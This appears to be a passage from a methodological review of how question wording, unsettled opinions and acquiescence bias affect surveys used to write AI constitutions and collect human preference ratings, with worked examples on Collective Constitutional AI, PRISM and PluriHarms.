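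Question wording could still substantially change the size of a difference. People on each side approved less of a balanced response than of one that took their side, by somewhat under 10% on average. With the wording "This AI response is fair" instead, the drop was at most 2%. A developer deciding whether users would accept a balanced chatbot would see a small drop with the first wording and almost none with the second.

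Two features of the design limit what it can show about wording. The statements differ in meaning as well as in words, since a person can consider a response fair without approving of it. Everyone also rated all seven statements, five of them together on one screen in random order, so people could keep their answers consistent. The ratings correlated strongly, but might have correlated less if people had not seen the statements together. The weakest correlations involved the statement about bias, the only one for which agreement was a criticism. In a split-ballot version, each person would see a single statement.

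On this evidence, most of these statements would give a developer much the same ranking of responses from best to worst. Wording matters more if the developer adopts everything above a fixed level of support, because each statement could then produce a different list.

### Reducing the effect of wording and order

Randomizing the order of questions is the easiest remedy for order effects. If half the sample sees question A first and the other half sees question B first, order still affects the answers, but it no longer pushes them all the same way, and the researcher can measure the effect. Stray and colleagues also randomized which side came first in their balanced responses. Randomizing order cannot correct for anything that every participant sees, such as the invitation.

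The introduction to a survey needs to be tested separately. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a design in which participants answer questions about AI, read a packet of material such as news features, and then answer again. The researchers measure how far views change to find out whether describing AI in human terms affects opinions. A project like Collective Constitutional AI could use the same design to compare two sets of instructions.

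For important questions, researchers can use several wordings and report the spread. Suppose four random groups of 250 people each see a different wording of the same principle, and support is 62%, 68%, 71% and 75%. The average is 69%. Treating the answers as one sample of 1,000 gives a standard error of 1.5 points and a 95% margin of error of about 3 points, but this ignores how results might differ under other reasonable wordings. Treating the four wordings as a sample of all reasonable ones gives a standard error of 5.5/√4 = 2.7 points, where 5.5 is the standard deviation across wordings and 4 is the number of wordings. With only four wordings, the 95% margin is about 9 points. Adding wordings would reduce this margin, whereas adding respondents would barely change it.

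A margin that wide can change whether a statement near the cutoff is included. In Collective Constitutional AI, where the cutoff was a score of 0.723, a wording that lowered agreement from 87% to 84% in both opinion groups would reduce a statement's score from 0.76 to 0.71 and exclude it. Huang and colleagues could estimate the typical spread between wordings from votes they already have, because participants often expressed one idea in several ways. For example, the researchers grouped "The AI should tell the truth", "The AI should be honest" and "Ai should not lie" as similar. The estimate should include wordings that missed the cutoff, because leaving them out would make the spread look too small.

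Balanced arguments are another common remedy. A survey can present the case for a chatbot refusing to give medical advice and the case for it answering, then ask which comes closer to the respondent's view. This also avoids the problems of the agree-disagree format. But someone has to choose the arguments, and presenting two sides is itself a position. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when a response gave both sides instead of only theirs. The balanced responses had paragraphs of equal length, so Stray and colleagues attribute such large drops to people objecting to the other side being included at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

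Researchers can catch some problems earlier by testing questions on people like the intended respondents and asking what they understood the words to mean. This seems to be rare in research on AI. Tahaei and colleagues found that 38 of the 44 survey papers they reviewed reported no feedback from participants at the design stage. They also found Western assumptions in how surveys presented ethical concepts. People from other backgrounds might have noticed these assumptions.

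### If no wording is neutral

A critic could object that this account assumes a true answer that better wording would reveal. If every question has some frame, there is no neutral version to compare it with, and the term "wording error" is misleading. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) accept much of this objection in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, arguing that the setting in which people decide shapes their preferences and that no collective will exists independently of the procedure used to find it.

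They still consider some procedures better than others. They argue that a reasonable representation of what people want must respond to real changes in people's preferences, even though it is an interpretation and may be wrong. They want designers to state their choices openly so that others can challenge them. They compare the results to a compass, which helps a group find its way without prescribing a route, and warn against using such results to make binding decisions.

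A split-ballot experiment shows how much answers depend on the researcher's choice of wording, and it doesn't need a neutral wording to do so. If support for a principle stays between 85% and 90% in every wording that people on different sides consider fair, the lack of a neutral wording makes little practical difference. If support ranges from 45% to 65%, the survey has not established that the public wants the principle, and a developer who adopts it is relying partly on its own choice of words. Sensitivity to wording matters more for a constitution than for an opinion poll, because training a model on a principle is closer to the binding use that Revel and Pénigaud warn against.

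## Answers from people with no settled opinion

Question wording and order can easily sway people who have no settled opinion. Survey researchers call an answer from someone with no opinion a non-attitude. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Someone who has never considered whether a chatbot should put the common good before individual liberty can still click "Agree".

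### Random answers and improvised answers

The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people's answers to the same policy question changed almost at random. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did.

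Converse proposed that some people held firm opinions and everyone else answered as if flipping a coin. If the firm opinions are evenly divided, the correlation between any two interviews equals the share of people with firm opinions, however much time has passed. Gradual changes of mind would instead make the correlation fall as the time between interviews grows. If opinions drift at a steady rate and answers two years apart have a correlation of 0.3, answers four years apart should have a correlation of 0.3² = 0.09.

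John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered a rival account in 1992, arguing that most people hold many considerations about an issue, some of them conflicting, and answer according to whichever come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic similarly argued that people often construct preferences when asked for them. For example, people may choose one option over another but rate the second higher on a numerical scale.

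Suppose three-quarters of the considerations in a person's mind favor a chatbot refusing to give medical advice, and the person answers based on whichever one happens to come to mind. That person would agree with refusal 75% of the time and would give the same answer twice with a probability of 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%. If half the population leaned this way and half leaned equally far the other way, 62.5% of people would repeat their answer. The figure would be the same if 25% of people had firm opinions and 75% answered at random, so researchers could not tell the two populations apart by asking twice. They could do so by asking ten times, because most people in the first population would choose their usual side seven or eight times, while a quarter of the second would choose the same side every time and the rest would choose each side about half the time.

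Some people with no settled opinion answer at random. Their answers carry no information about their values and distort the result much as careless clicking does. Others improvise an answer, which carries some information because it depends on what they consider relevant, but they may answer differently when another question brings other considerations to mind. A developer should therefore discard random answers if it can identify them, but collect improvised answers under several wordings and average them.

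People with settled opinions can also give unstable answers. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that much of the instability Converse found came from vague questions, which such people could interpret differently each time they were asked.

### Asking the same person again

A test-retest check measures stability directly by asking the same people the same question again later. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, a moral question that researchers have used to design AI tools. They ran two studies on Prolific, with 30 and 82 participants, over up to ten sessions in two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, including six that the researchers repeated throughout with the patients and their characteristics in a different order.

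For each repeated pair, the researchers calculated the share of a participant's choices that went to the patient they chose more often. In the second study, this share was at least 99% for the three uncontroversial pairs and between 86% and 88% for the three controversial ones. Someone who chose at random 20 times would average about 59%, because they would usually choose one patient more often by chance. Most participants therefore had a real preference, although it varied somewhat. Participants chose less consistently on pairs they found difficult and on those they took longer to decide.

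Participants' choices on one controversial pair split 53% to 47%. Most of the split came from disagreement between people, since participants stuck with their usual choice 86% of the time on average. A single round of questions could not have shown this, because random answers could have produced the same split.

People's choices between chatbot responses may be less stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test in which 10 people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of the comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had originally called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Random answers would favor the same response again 40% of the time, since two of the five options on the scale favor each response, so even the slight preferences seem to have carried some information.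 The gap between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance, because its standard error is about 11 points.

In contrast, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that when people rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, every repeated rating was within one point of the original. People may not need to weigh their values as much to judge similarity, though a coarse scale also hides small changes.

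### Conflicting ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check whether people's ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine the ratings. The paper looks for conflicts in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people on Prolific rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

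Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% |

Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 44 involved exactly the same prompt, response and model. The researchers read these cases and classified them by their likely cause:

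- They classified 25 as non-attitudes. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100.
- They classified 14 as constructed preferences, meaning preferences improvised from whatever stood out. One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model both 87 and 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced one time and evasive the other.
- They attributed four to measurement problems, such as a score of 47 for a response that merely repeated the prompt.
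- They considered one a genuine but unsettled preference, about a chatbot that agreed with a political statement.

Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases for their conflicting scores, so the 57% they classified as non-attitudes does not estimate how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. They called a case a non-attitude if they could not think of a plausible preference about the content, which made greetings and thanks almost certain to qualify. All 25 non-attitudes concerned generic or factual exchanges. Only four of the 44 cases concerned values, and the researchers classified three of those as constructed preferences and one as genuine. The results are evidence that people rate small talk carelessly, but they provide little evidence that people lack opinions on moral questions.

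The PRISM ratings may not come from separate occasions either. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) explains that after the first turn of a conversation, participants scored two responses from the same model side by side. A model can produce the same reply to "thank you" twice, so participants may have given some of the conflicting scores on a single screen. The three scores for the greeting must have come from at least two screens, but the person may have compared each reply with different alternatives.

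Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. They found a similar rate, 55%, in a robustness check that used the same similarity threshold but included 43,933 pairs instead of 683. If the larger set paired different responses to the same prompt, many of its inconsistencies would be ordinary judgments that one response was better.

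### The wording test

The PluriHarms comparison uses only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. One researcher decided which pairs had equivalent prompts and, in the other pairs, which prompt people should find more harmful.

In four of the seven pairs, the two prompts differed in substance. For example, one prompt asked how a school records and shares grades, while its partner asked what personal details the school keeps. Ghafouri and colleagues expected people to rate the second as more harmful, and about half did so by more than 15 points. Across the four pairs, about 106 differences of this size were in the expected direction, so the 240 "inconsistent" pairs include some that the researchers' follow-up analysis counted as correct.

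The three equivalent pairs provide better evidence. 16.7% of their paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Almost all the large differences came from this pair and another about finding weaknesses in software. The third pair, about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, produced few because nearly everyone considered both questions harmless.

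People could also have seen real differences between the supposedly equivalent prompts. One reactor prompt mentioned ignoring alarms, while the other described the aim as maximizing power output, which may sound more like normal operation. The first had an average rating of 80 and the second 65. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey to test wording, but it adds little because it had only 15 participants and two pairs.

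### Do consistent raters see more harm?

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that inconsistent raters are also more lenient. They split the PluriHarms raters at the median of an "inconsistency ratio". The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and a person's ratio correlated with their average harm rating at −0.65.

The researchers then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters and recording whether the majority scored each prompt above 50. They report that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, however, using only the more consistent half reversed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half reversed 11. The published figure is probably the sum of the two, which is 28 verdicts, or 18.7%. The 13.2 points is likewise the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half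 would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

Dropping half the raters at random would also change some verdicts, because Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts, aiming for 64% to fall in the middle three of 11 harm levels. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many verdicts random removal would reverse, so the 17 reversals can't be compared with that number.

The link between consistency and harsher ratings could partly be a product of the scale. The inconsistency ratio compares the spread of a person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, with the spread among that person's ratings in general:

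inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme ÷ expected variance of an equally large random set of the person's ratings

If someone rates every prompt between 90 and 100, the variance is small in both parts of the ratio. The ratio would be close to 1, so this person would not automatically look consistent. The problem arises when people use the top of the scale only for serious prompts. For example, two people might rank ten prompts in the same order, but one would rate each prompt 30 points higher if the scale did not stop at 100.

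| Rater | Five serious prompts | Five milder prompts | Ratio for the serious prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 0.27 |
| Harsh | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 0.12 |

The harsh rater looks more than twice as consistent, although neither person answers at random. If the milder prompts formed a theme, the lenient rater would look more consistent, with a ratio of 0.27 compared with 0.37 for the harsh rater. The effect therefore depends on which themes the analysis includes. Ghafouri and colleagues included only harm themes with at least five prompts, and harmless prompts could fall outside every theme, so serious prompts probably counted for more. The ceiling could therefore produce some of the reported correlation, though nobody has calculated how much.

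A low ratio is also a questionable sign of good judgment. Li and colleagues wrote prompts at different levels of harm, and people's ratings broadly followed those levels, with a rank correlation of 0.59. Someone who notices these differences will vary their ratings within a theme and get a higher ratio than someone who rates every prompt about self-harm 95. Repeating identical prompts would show whether ratings vary because people are inconsistent or because they notice real differences, but each participant in PluriHarms rated each prompt once.

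### How Ghafouri and colleagues answer objections

One objection is that random errors average out. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot responses, supports this. It repeatedly split human preferences into random halves and found that the results from the two halves had a reliability of 0.966 or higher. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that some inconsistencies are systematic, and a wording effect that everyone shares would indeed appear in both halves. But their evidence that inconsistency makes harm ratings more lenient is weaker than they suggest.

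A related objection is that statistical models could account for the noise by estimating each person's reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but argue that different problems need different treatments. A model that only gives unstable answers less weight cannot distinguish people who had no opinion from people who responded to the wording.

The researchers argue against inattention as an explanation because the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with content and wording. They also found that demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation in the inconsistency ratio, so developers could not solve the problem by screening out particular groups.

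They respond to the objection that developers may come to rely less on human preferences by arguing that safety training, personalization and evaluation still use them. They concede that it is not known how common these problems are in other datasets or how filtering affects trained models.

They extend this concern to constitutions, suggesting that people may endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered, and that "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" might receive different levels of support. Kirk and colleagues found some related evidence in PRISM, where the qualities people said they wanted in a chatbot correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a response. Unsettled opinions could explain this, but so could the conversations or the design of the task.

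PRISM participants also wrote instructions, averaging 40 words, for an ideal chatbot. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) treats these as "top of mind" preferences, influenced by recent news and familiarity with AI. On Zaller and Feldman's account, the instructions would be a useful record of what people think of first but an incomplete list of what they value.

### "Don't know" and "Pass"

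Survey researchers disagree about whether to offer a "don't know" option. Supporters consider it a valid answer and believe that forcing people to choose produces worse data. Opponents believe it gives people an easy way to avoid thinking. Even when the option is offered, some people with no settled opinion still give one, as many did when asked about the obscure Monetary Control Bill.

Offering a "don't know" option seems to cause little harm in labeling work. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which half the labelers were given this option. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels did not change. This suggests that labelers did not use it to avoid work, but it may also mean that people without an opinion still guessed. In another study, labelers marked "uncertain" more often for some kinds of text, and models also performed worse on those kinds.

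Collective Constitutional AI gave participants a "Pass / Unsure" button, but a pass is hard to interpret. A participant might have no opinion, see good arguments on both sides, not understand the statement, or want to move on. A high pass rate can indicate that a statement needs clearer wording or further discussion, but not which of the two it needs.

Passes can also affect which statements become principles. Suppose that in each of two opinion groups, 56 people agree with a statement, 4 disagree and 10 pass. If passes count as votes, 80% of each group agrees and the group-aware consensus score is 0.80² = 0.64, below the project's cutoff of 0.723. If passes don't count, 93% of each group agrees and the score is 0.87, above the cutoff. Counting passes lowers the score as much as disagreement would, while excluding them can give a statement a high score even when few people have an opinion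 on it. Organizers should publish the pass rate beside the score. They could also offer separate buttons for "No opinion", "Mixed feelings" and "I don't understand".

### Repeated questions and certainty ratings

Developers can measure how stable people's answers are by showing them some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, preferably in another session, or otherwise after at least 20 other items. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. OpenAI could have included repeats when participants returned for the CoVal follow-up.

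Repeating a question is a better way to evaluate the question than the person answering it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items to estimate someone's consistency. With 20 items, a person whose true rate of repeating an answer is 80% still has about a 9% chance of scoring below 70%. A project that excluded everyone below 70% would therefore lose some fairly reliable people.

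*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) describes a less drastic approach for a benchmark of how robots should act in social situations. Participants judged 20 of the 1,800 scenarios twice, and the researchers gave more weight to participants whose choices were more stable. This reduces the influence of random answers, but it also gives less say to people who are torn between two values. Someone who rejects every action would count as perfectly stable. Each participant should arguably have an equal say in a constitution, so it may be fairer to use repeated scenarios to find unsettled questions than to give anyone's vote less weight.

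A cheaper method is to ask people how certain they are of each answer. After its retest, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the "much better" judgments to test models. Certainty ratings still need checking against repeated answers because some people express strong opinions about everything. Excluding weak preferences would also overstate how much people care about the choice.

### Information and deliberation

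Unlike repeated questions or certainty ratings, explaining an issue before asking about it can help people form an opinion. People with firm opinions may change little, but for those with none, the explanation may supply most of the considerations they use, so whoever writes it could largely determine their answers. Researchers can measure this influence by giving randomly assigned groups different explanations that experts on each side consider fair, then comparing the groups' answers.

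Deliberation also exposes people to considerations that other participants raise. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample answers questions about an issue, learns about it, discusses it in small groups, and then answers the same questions again. Revel and Pénigaud describe the result as what the public would think if it had a better chance to consider the issue. The poll therefore estimates a hypothetical public opinion, which may differ from what most people think now.

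Discussion can also distort opinions. Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, note that groups often settle on compromises that neglect the interests of small communities. Organizers of a Swiss project to allocate arts funding therefore had participants meet first with people who had voted similarly and then in mixed groups. Deliberation is also demanding, and only 37 of the 300 randomly selected residents invited to the project accepted, so nonresponse bias could be large.

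There is little evidence on whether deliberation makes opinions about AI more stable. Yang and Bachmann report that organizers in Taiwan tracked how opinions shifted during December 2024 workshops on AI regulation. These shifts show that people responded to the discussion, but not whether they would give the same answers a month later. None of the AI projects described so far appears to have tested this.

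Researchers could test whether deliberation settles people's opinions by randomly assigning people to deliberate or not, then asking both groups the same questions twice, several weeks apart. Suppose each group has 500 people, and 88% of those who deliberated repeat their answer to a question, compared with 80% of those who didn't. The difference would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, so it would be easy to detect. Researchers should also vary the wording the second time, since people may repeat an answer because they remember defending it in front of others. If they have thought an opinion through, they should give the same answer even when the wording changes.

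## Acquiescence: agreeing whatever the statement says

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Someone with a settled opinion who agrees that a chatbot should refuse to give medical advice ought to disagree that it should give medical advice, but some people agree with both. Acquiescence is a particular concern for Collective Constitutional AI and Global Dialogues, because both ask people whether they agree with short statements.

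### Why people agree

One explanation for acquiescence is politeness. Respondents may see the researcher as an authority, or find it friendlier to say yes. Another is satisficing, where people think of a reason why the statement might be true and stop before they look for reasons against it. People who don't know what to think may treat "agree" as the default. Some researchers also regard acquiescence as a personality trait.

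The remedy depends on why respondents agree. A more neutral invitation might help if they are being polite, a more attentive panel if they are satisficing, and a short explanation of the issue if they are uncertain.

### How large the effect is

Researchers measure acquiescence with split-ballot experiments that compare a statement with its opposite. Without acquiescence, the share who agree with the statement should equal the share who disagree with its opposite. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate by the survey researcher Jon Krosnick that the effect is around 10%. (The language models Braun tested leaned toward "no" in English instead.)

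Hill and Roberts (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, correct an error in their 2023 study of the same name but stand by its main finding that acquiescence substantially affects survey answers. The 2023 study asked people in the United States and China 53 questions about political beliefs, each in two opposite versions. On all but one question, more people appeared to hold the belief when they could express it by agreeing than when they had to disagree.

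| Claim | Agreed with the claim | Disagreed with its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| The FBI director alerted Congress to new Clinton emails in October 2016 | 64% | 22% |
| Presidential candidates should accept a narrow defeat | 80% | 52% |
| Regular people sometimes need to be a little violent to get votes counted correctly | 24% | 12% |

The questions about accepting defeat and using violence are the closest to value elicitation, because they ask what people ought to do. A researcher who asked only the first version of the question about defeat would report that four in five Americans want losing candidates to accept the result, while one who asked only the opposite version would report about half.

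These are some of the larger gaps, and their size depends heavily on the panel. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* describes a replication of part of the study. The average gap was 14.7 percentage points in 2020 and 11.7 in 2025 on Lucid, the online marketplace that had supplied one of the original samples, but only 4.9 points on Forthright, a panel with better response quality.

This comparison favors satisficing as an explanation, at least for online panels. Random clicking could not have produced the gap, because people who click at random agree with both a statement and its opposite about half the time. The careless respondents on Lucid must therefore have leaned toward "true". They may have just chosen the first option, which looks the same as acquiescence if "true" is always listed first. Researchers can tell the two apart by reversing the order of the options for half the sample.

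Satisficing doesn't fully explain acquiescence, because the 2023 study still found it on factual questions when people were paid for correct answers. Politeness toward an interviewer cannot be the main cause, since the surveys were online and had no interviewer. The evidence on whether uncertainty contributes is mixed, and some of it comes from comparing different kinds of people.

### Education, politics and country

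The usual view since the 1960s has been that less educated people acquiesce more. Angus Campbell and colleagues reported in *The American Voter* (1960) that less educated people had falsely appeared more authoritarian on an attitude scale because they were more likely to agree with its statements.

Hill and Roberts originally reported the same relationship with education, but they had not noticed that the survey company recorded the education of 14 respondents as −3105. Correcting this reversed the result, so that more educated people seemed to acquiesce more. They called the new result surprising and asked for further study.

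The replication suggests that the reversed result was misleading too. More educated people again acquiesced more on Lucid, but education made no difference on Forthright, where the researchers could check people's answers against the company's records. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* attributes the relationship on Lucid to inattentive and fraudulent respondents. Someone who falsely claims a postgraduate degree probably doesn't read the other questions carefully. A weaker relationship remained even among people on Lucid who passed every attention check.

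Strong liberals and strong conservatives also acquiesced more than people with weaker political views. In an interview with IGCC, a University of California research institute, Seth Hill said the researchers did not fully understand this, since strong ideologues should have the firmest beliefs. Both this result and the replication's finding that political knowledge was unrelated to acquiescence are hard to reconcile with uncertainty as the main cause.

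Acquiescence can exaggerate political differences. In the 2023 study, the link between people's politics and their belief in widely reported fake stories was 45% weaker when people had to reject a statement to show that they believed a story. A developer who compares how liberals and conservatives vote on rules for a chatbot could likewise overestimate how much the two groups differ.

Evidence on how acquiescence differs between countries is limited. It was generally greater in the Chinese sample than in the American ones, and the gap reached 43 points on a question about whether Barack Obama was born outside the United States. Culture could explain the difference, but so could unfamiliarity, since many of the questions concerned American politics. The samples also came from different companies.

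Differences in acquiescence between countries would matter most for international projects such as Global Dialogues. Suppose that 60% of people in two countries really support a principle, but 5% always agree in one country and 25% in the other. Measured support would be 62% and 70%, and the organizers might report a cultural difference that doesn't exist. Translation and other problems with comparing countries can add to the error.

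### A simple model

To see how acquiescence affects a vote, suppose that a share *a* of people agree with every statement and everyone else votes on its content. If a share *p* of these other people agree, then

observed agreement = *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*

Acquiescence overstates agreement by *a*(1 − *p*). With *a* = 0.1, measured agreement rises from 10% to 19% for an unpopular statement, but only from 90% to 91% for a popular one.

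For the opposite statement, observed agreement is *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*). Adding the two gives

agreement with the statement + agreement with its opposite = 1 + *a*

The gap in a split-ballot experiment therefore estimates *a*. The 2025 replication implies that *a* is about 0.12 on Lucid and 0.05 on Forthright. People don't divide neatly into those who always agree and those who never agree automatically, so *a* is best understood as an average over a set of statements.

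Equal acquiescence doesn't change the order of statements within a single group, because a statement with more real support also has more observed support, whatever the value of *a*. A project that adopts the 50 statements with the highest agreement would therefore choose the same 50 as it would without acquiescence. A project that adopts every statement above 70% agreement could adopt extra ones, because with *a* = 0.1 a statement needs only about 67% real support to pass.

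Nobody has measured what share of participants in Collective Constitutional AI agreed with statements regardless of content, but the published scores set a rough upper limit. If a share *a* of each of the two opinion groups agreed with everything, no statement could have a group-aware consensus below *a*². Huang and colleagues report a minimum of 0.04, so *a* was at most about 0.2. This limit is approximate because the scores contain random error and *a* may have differed between the groups.

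Recruitment could have pushed *a* in either direction. The project used an opt-in supplier. Anyone who ticked every topic in both screening questions would have passed, so the screen favored people who say yes to everything, but it also reduced spam.

### Agreement across opinion groups

Group-aware consensus scores a statement by multiplying together the shares of each opinion group that agree with it. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, even one small group united against a statement can therefore keep its score low, despite a large majority in favor. The score is meant to favor statements that 70 to 80% of every group supports over those that only the largest groups want.

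Acquiescence weakens this protection even if it is equally common in both groups. The table below shows two pairs of statements. Revel and Pénigaud use the second pair, with support among Democrats and Republicans, to explain a different scoring rule.

| Real support in the two groups | Score if nobody always agrees | Score if 20% always agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 50% | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| 71% and 71% | 0.504 | 0.590 |
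| 80% and 10% | 0.080 | 0.235 |
| 30% and 35% | 0.105 | 0.211 |

In both pairs, the statement with more even support ranks higher without acquiescence and lower with it. To see why, write *p*₁ and *p*₂ for real support in the two groups and multiply out the observed shares:

score = (1 − *a*)²*p*₁*p*₂ + *a*(1 − *a*)(*p*₁ + *p*₂) + *a*²

The first term is the product that Polis is meant to measure. The second depends only on total support, so it treats 100% and 50% the same as 75% and 75%. As *a* increases, the second term counts for more, and the score behaves more like an ordinary average. The statement with 100% and 50% support and the one with 71% in each group swap order once *a* exceeds about 0.05. The statements in Revel and Pénigaud's example swap at about 0.09.

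In Collective Constitutional AI, acquiescence that was equal across groups probably had little effect on which statements made it into the constitution. If 20% of each group always agreed (*a* = 0.2), a statement with real support of 100% in one group and 65% in the other would score about the same as one with 81% in each, close to the cutoff of 0.723. Without acquiescence, they would score 0.65 and 0.66, a difference much smaller than the random error of about 0.05 in each score. A group that strongly opposed a statement could also still keep it below the cutoff. If everyone in one group supported a statement and everyone in the other opposed it except those who always agree, it would score only 0.20.

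Acquiescence is more serious when it differs between groups. Suppose 20% of group 2 always agree, but nobody in group 1 does. A statement with full support in group 1 and 50% real support in group 2 would score 0.60. With 50% real support in group 1 and full support in group 2, it would score 0.50, so only group 2 would lose part of its protection.

The way the groups are formed might even create such a difference. Polis groups people by how they voted, and people who agree with everything stand out on every statement that others reject. The software could therefore place many of them in the same group, which would partly reflect a habit of agreeing rather than shared opinions. Nobody appears to have tested this. The Computational Democracy Project warns that scores can vary significantly with the choice of groups.

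Revel and Pénigaud explain that Remesh uses a different scoring rule, which ranks each statement by its support in the group that likes it least. If *a* is the same in every group, it cannot change the ranking, because the group with the least real support also has the least observed support. But the rule ignores support in all other groups, so it would rank a statement with 51% support in each of two groups above one with 100% in one group and 50% in the other.

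The group-aware consensus score is still in use. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* presents a tool that any community can use to write a constitution, and the tool relies on this score.

### Acquiescence and low polarization

Huang and colleagues also calculated a polarization index for each statement:

polarization index = 1 − |share agreeing − share disagreeing|

The index is 1 when votes split evenly and 0 when they are unanimous. Its median was 0.25, or 0.23 when adjusted for passes. The researchers concluded that participants tended to agree on how chatbots should behave, and suggested that public participation in AI development could transcend partisan divides.

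Acquiescence makes majority support look larger and so reduces the index. For a statement with a real split of 60 to 40, the index should be 0.80. With *a* = 0.2, observed agreement is 68% and disagreement 32%, so the index falls to 0.64. Ignoring passes, acquiescence multiplies the index by 1 − *a* for any statement that most people really support.

The finding of low polarization still holds after this correction. If *a* were 0.2, the median of 0.25 would correspond to a true value of about 0.31, or a split of roughly 84 to 16 instead of 87.5 to 12.5. Most statements would still have broad support.

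For unpopular statements, acquiescence has the opposite effect. If 20% of people really agree and 80% disagree, the index should be 0.40, but with *a* = 0.2 it rises to 0.72. A proposal that most people reject can therefore look controversial.

The content of the statements is a better reason to doubt that the vote revealed a deep consensus. Few people would oppose an AI that is "respectful" or "reliable", even after careful thought. Agreement with such statements is real, not acquiescence, but it is little evidence of how people would resolve a conflict between two principles they support.

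### Asking a statement and its opposite

The most direct remedy is to show random halves of the sample opposite versions of a statement. Suppose 85.6% agree that "The AI should give its own opinion when asked" and 24.4% agree that "The AI should keep its own opinion to itself when asked". The shares add up to 110%, so *a* = 0.10. Real support among people who vote on the content is

*p* = (0.856 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.84

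The correction in the 2023 study gives a different estimate, 80.6%, by averaging agreement with the statement (85.6%) and disagreement with its opposite (75.6%). This assumes that acquiescence raises the first figure as much as it lowers the second. In the model with a share *a* who always agree, acquiescence raises agreement with the popular statement by only 1.6 points but lowers disagreement with the unpopular opposite by 8.4 points. Hill and Roberts acknowledged that their assumption was untested and recommended showing the results for each version separately.

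Passes can hide acquiescence. If 10% of people always agree and 10% of the rest pass on both versions, the agreement shares add up to only 101%, and acquiescence seems almost absent. Researchers should exclude passes before adding the shares. A pass button doesn't remove acquiescence. On Forthright, the difference between versions was largest when people could answer "Not sure".

Estimating *a* precisely from a single pair of statements takes many votes. With 500 people per version, the standard error of *a* in the example is about 2.5 percentage points. With 70 per version, roughly what Collective Constitutional AI could have had by splitting the votes on one statement, it is 6.6 points. Averaging over 20 such pairs would reduce the error to about 1.5 points if the votes were independent, which is enough to estimate *a* for the project as a whole.

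The votes that Huang and colleagues published allow a rougher check. The project's seed statements on the common good and individual liberty were near-opposites, and neither reached consensus across the groups. Anyone could count how many participants agreed with both. Some of those participants may have seen merit in each statement, so the count would not measure acquiescence exactly.

### When reversed statements confuse people

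Reversed statements also create errors. A person who supports honesty has to disagree with a negative when the statement is "The AI should not always be honest", and some people will miss the "not". Braun notes a similar problem with questions that begin "Don't you agree", where it is unclear what "yes" means.

Misreading can look like acquiescence. Suppose nobody always agrees, but a share *m* of people overlook the "not" in the negated statement and answer as if they had seen the original. If *p* is the real support for the original, the agreement shares for the two statements add up to 1 + *m*(2*p* − 1). With *m* = 0.1 and real support of 84%, the sum is 1.07, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that 7% of people always agree. With real support of 16%, the sum is 0.93. Because the error changes direction, it cancels out over a balanced set of popular and unpopular statements, whereas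 acquiescence does not.

In the 2023 study, the gap had the same direction for unpopular claims, such as the one about violence, as for popular ones, which suggests that misreading does not explain most of the results. The gap was also slightly larger on the 35 questions with the clearest opposites than on the rest, so ambiguous wording was not the main cause.

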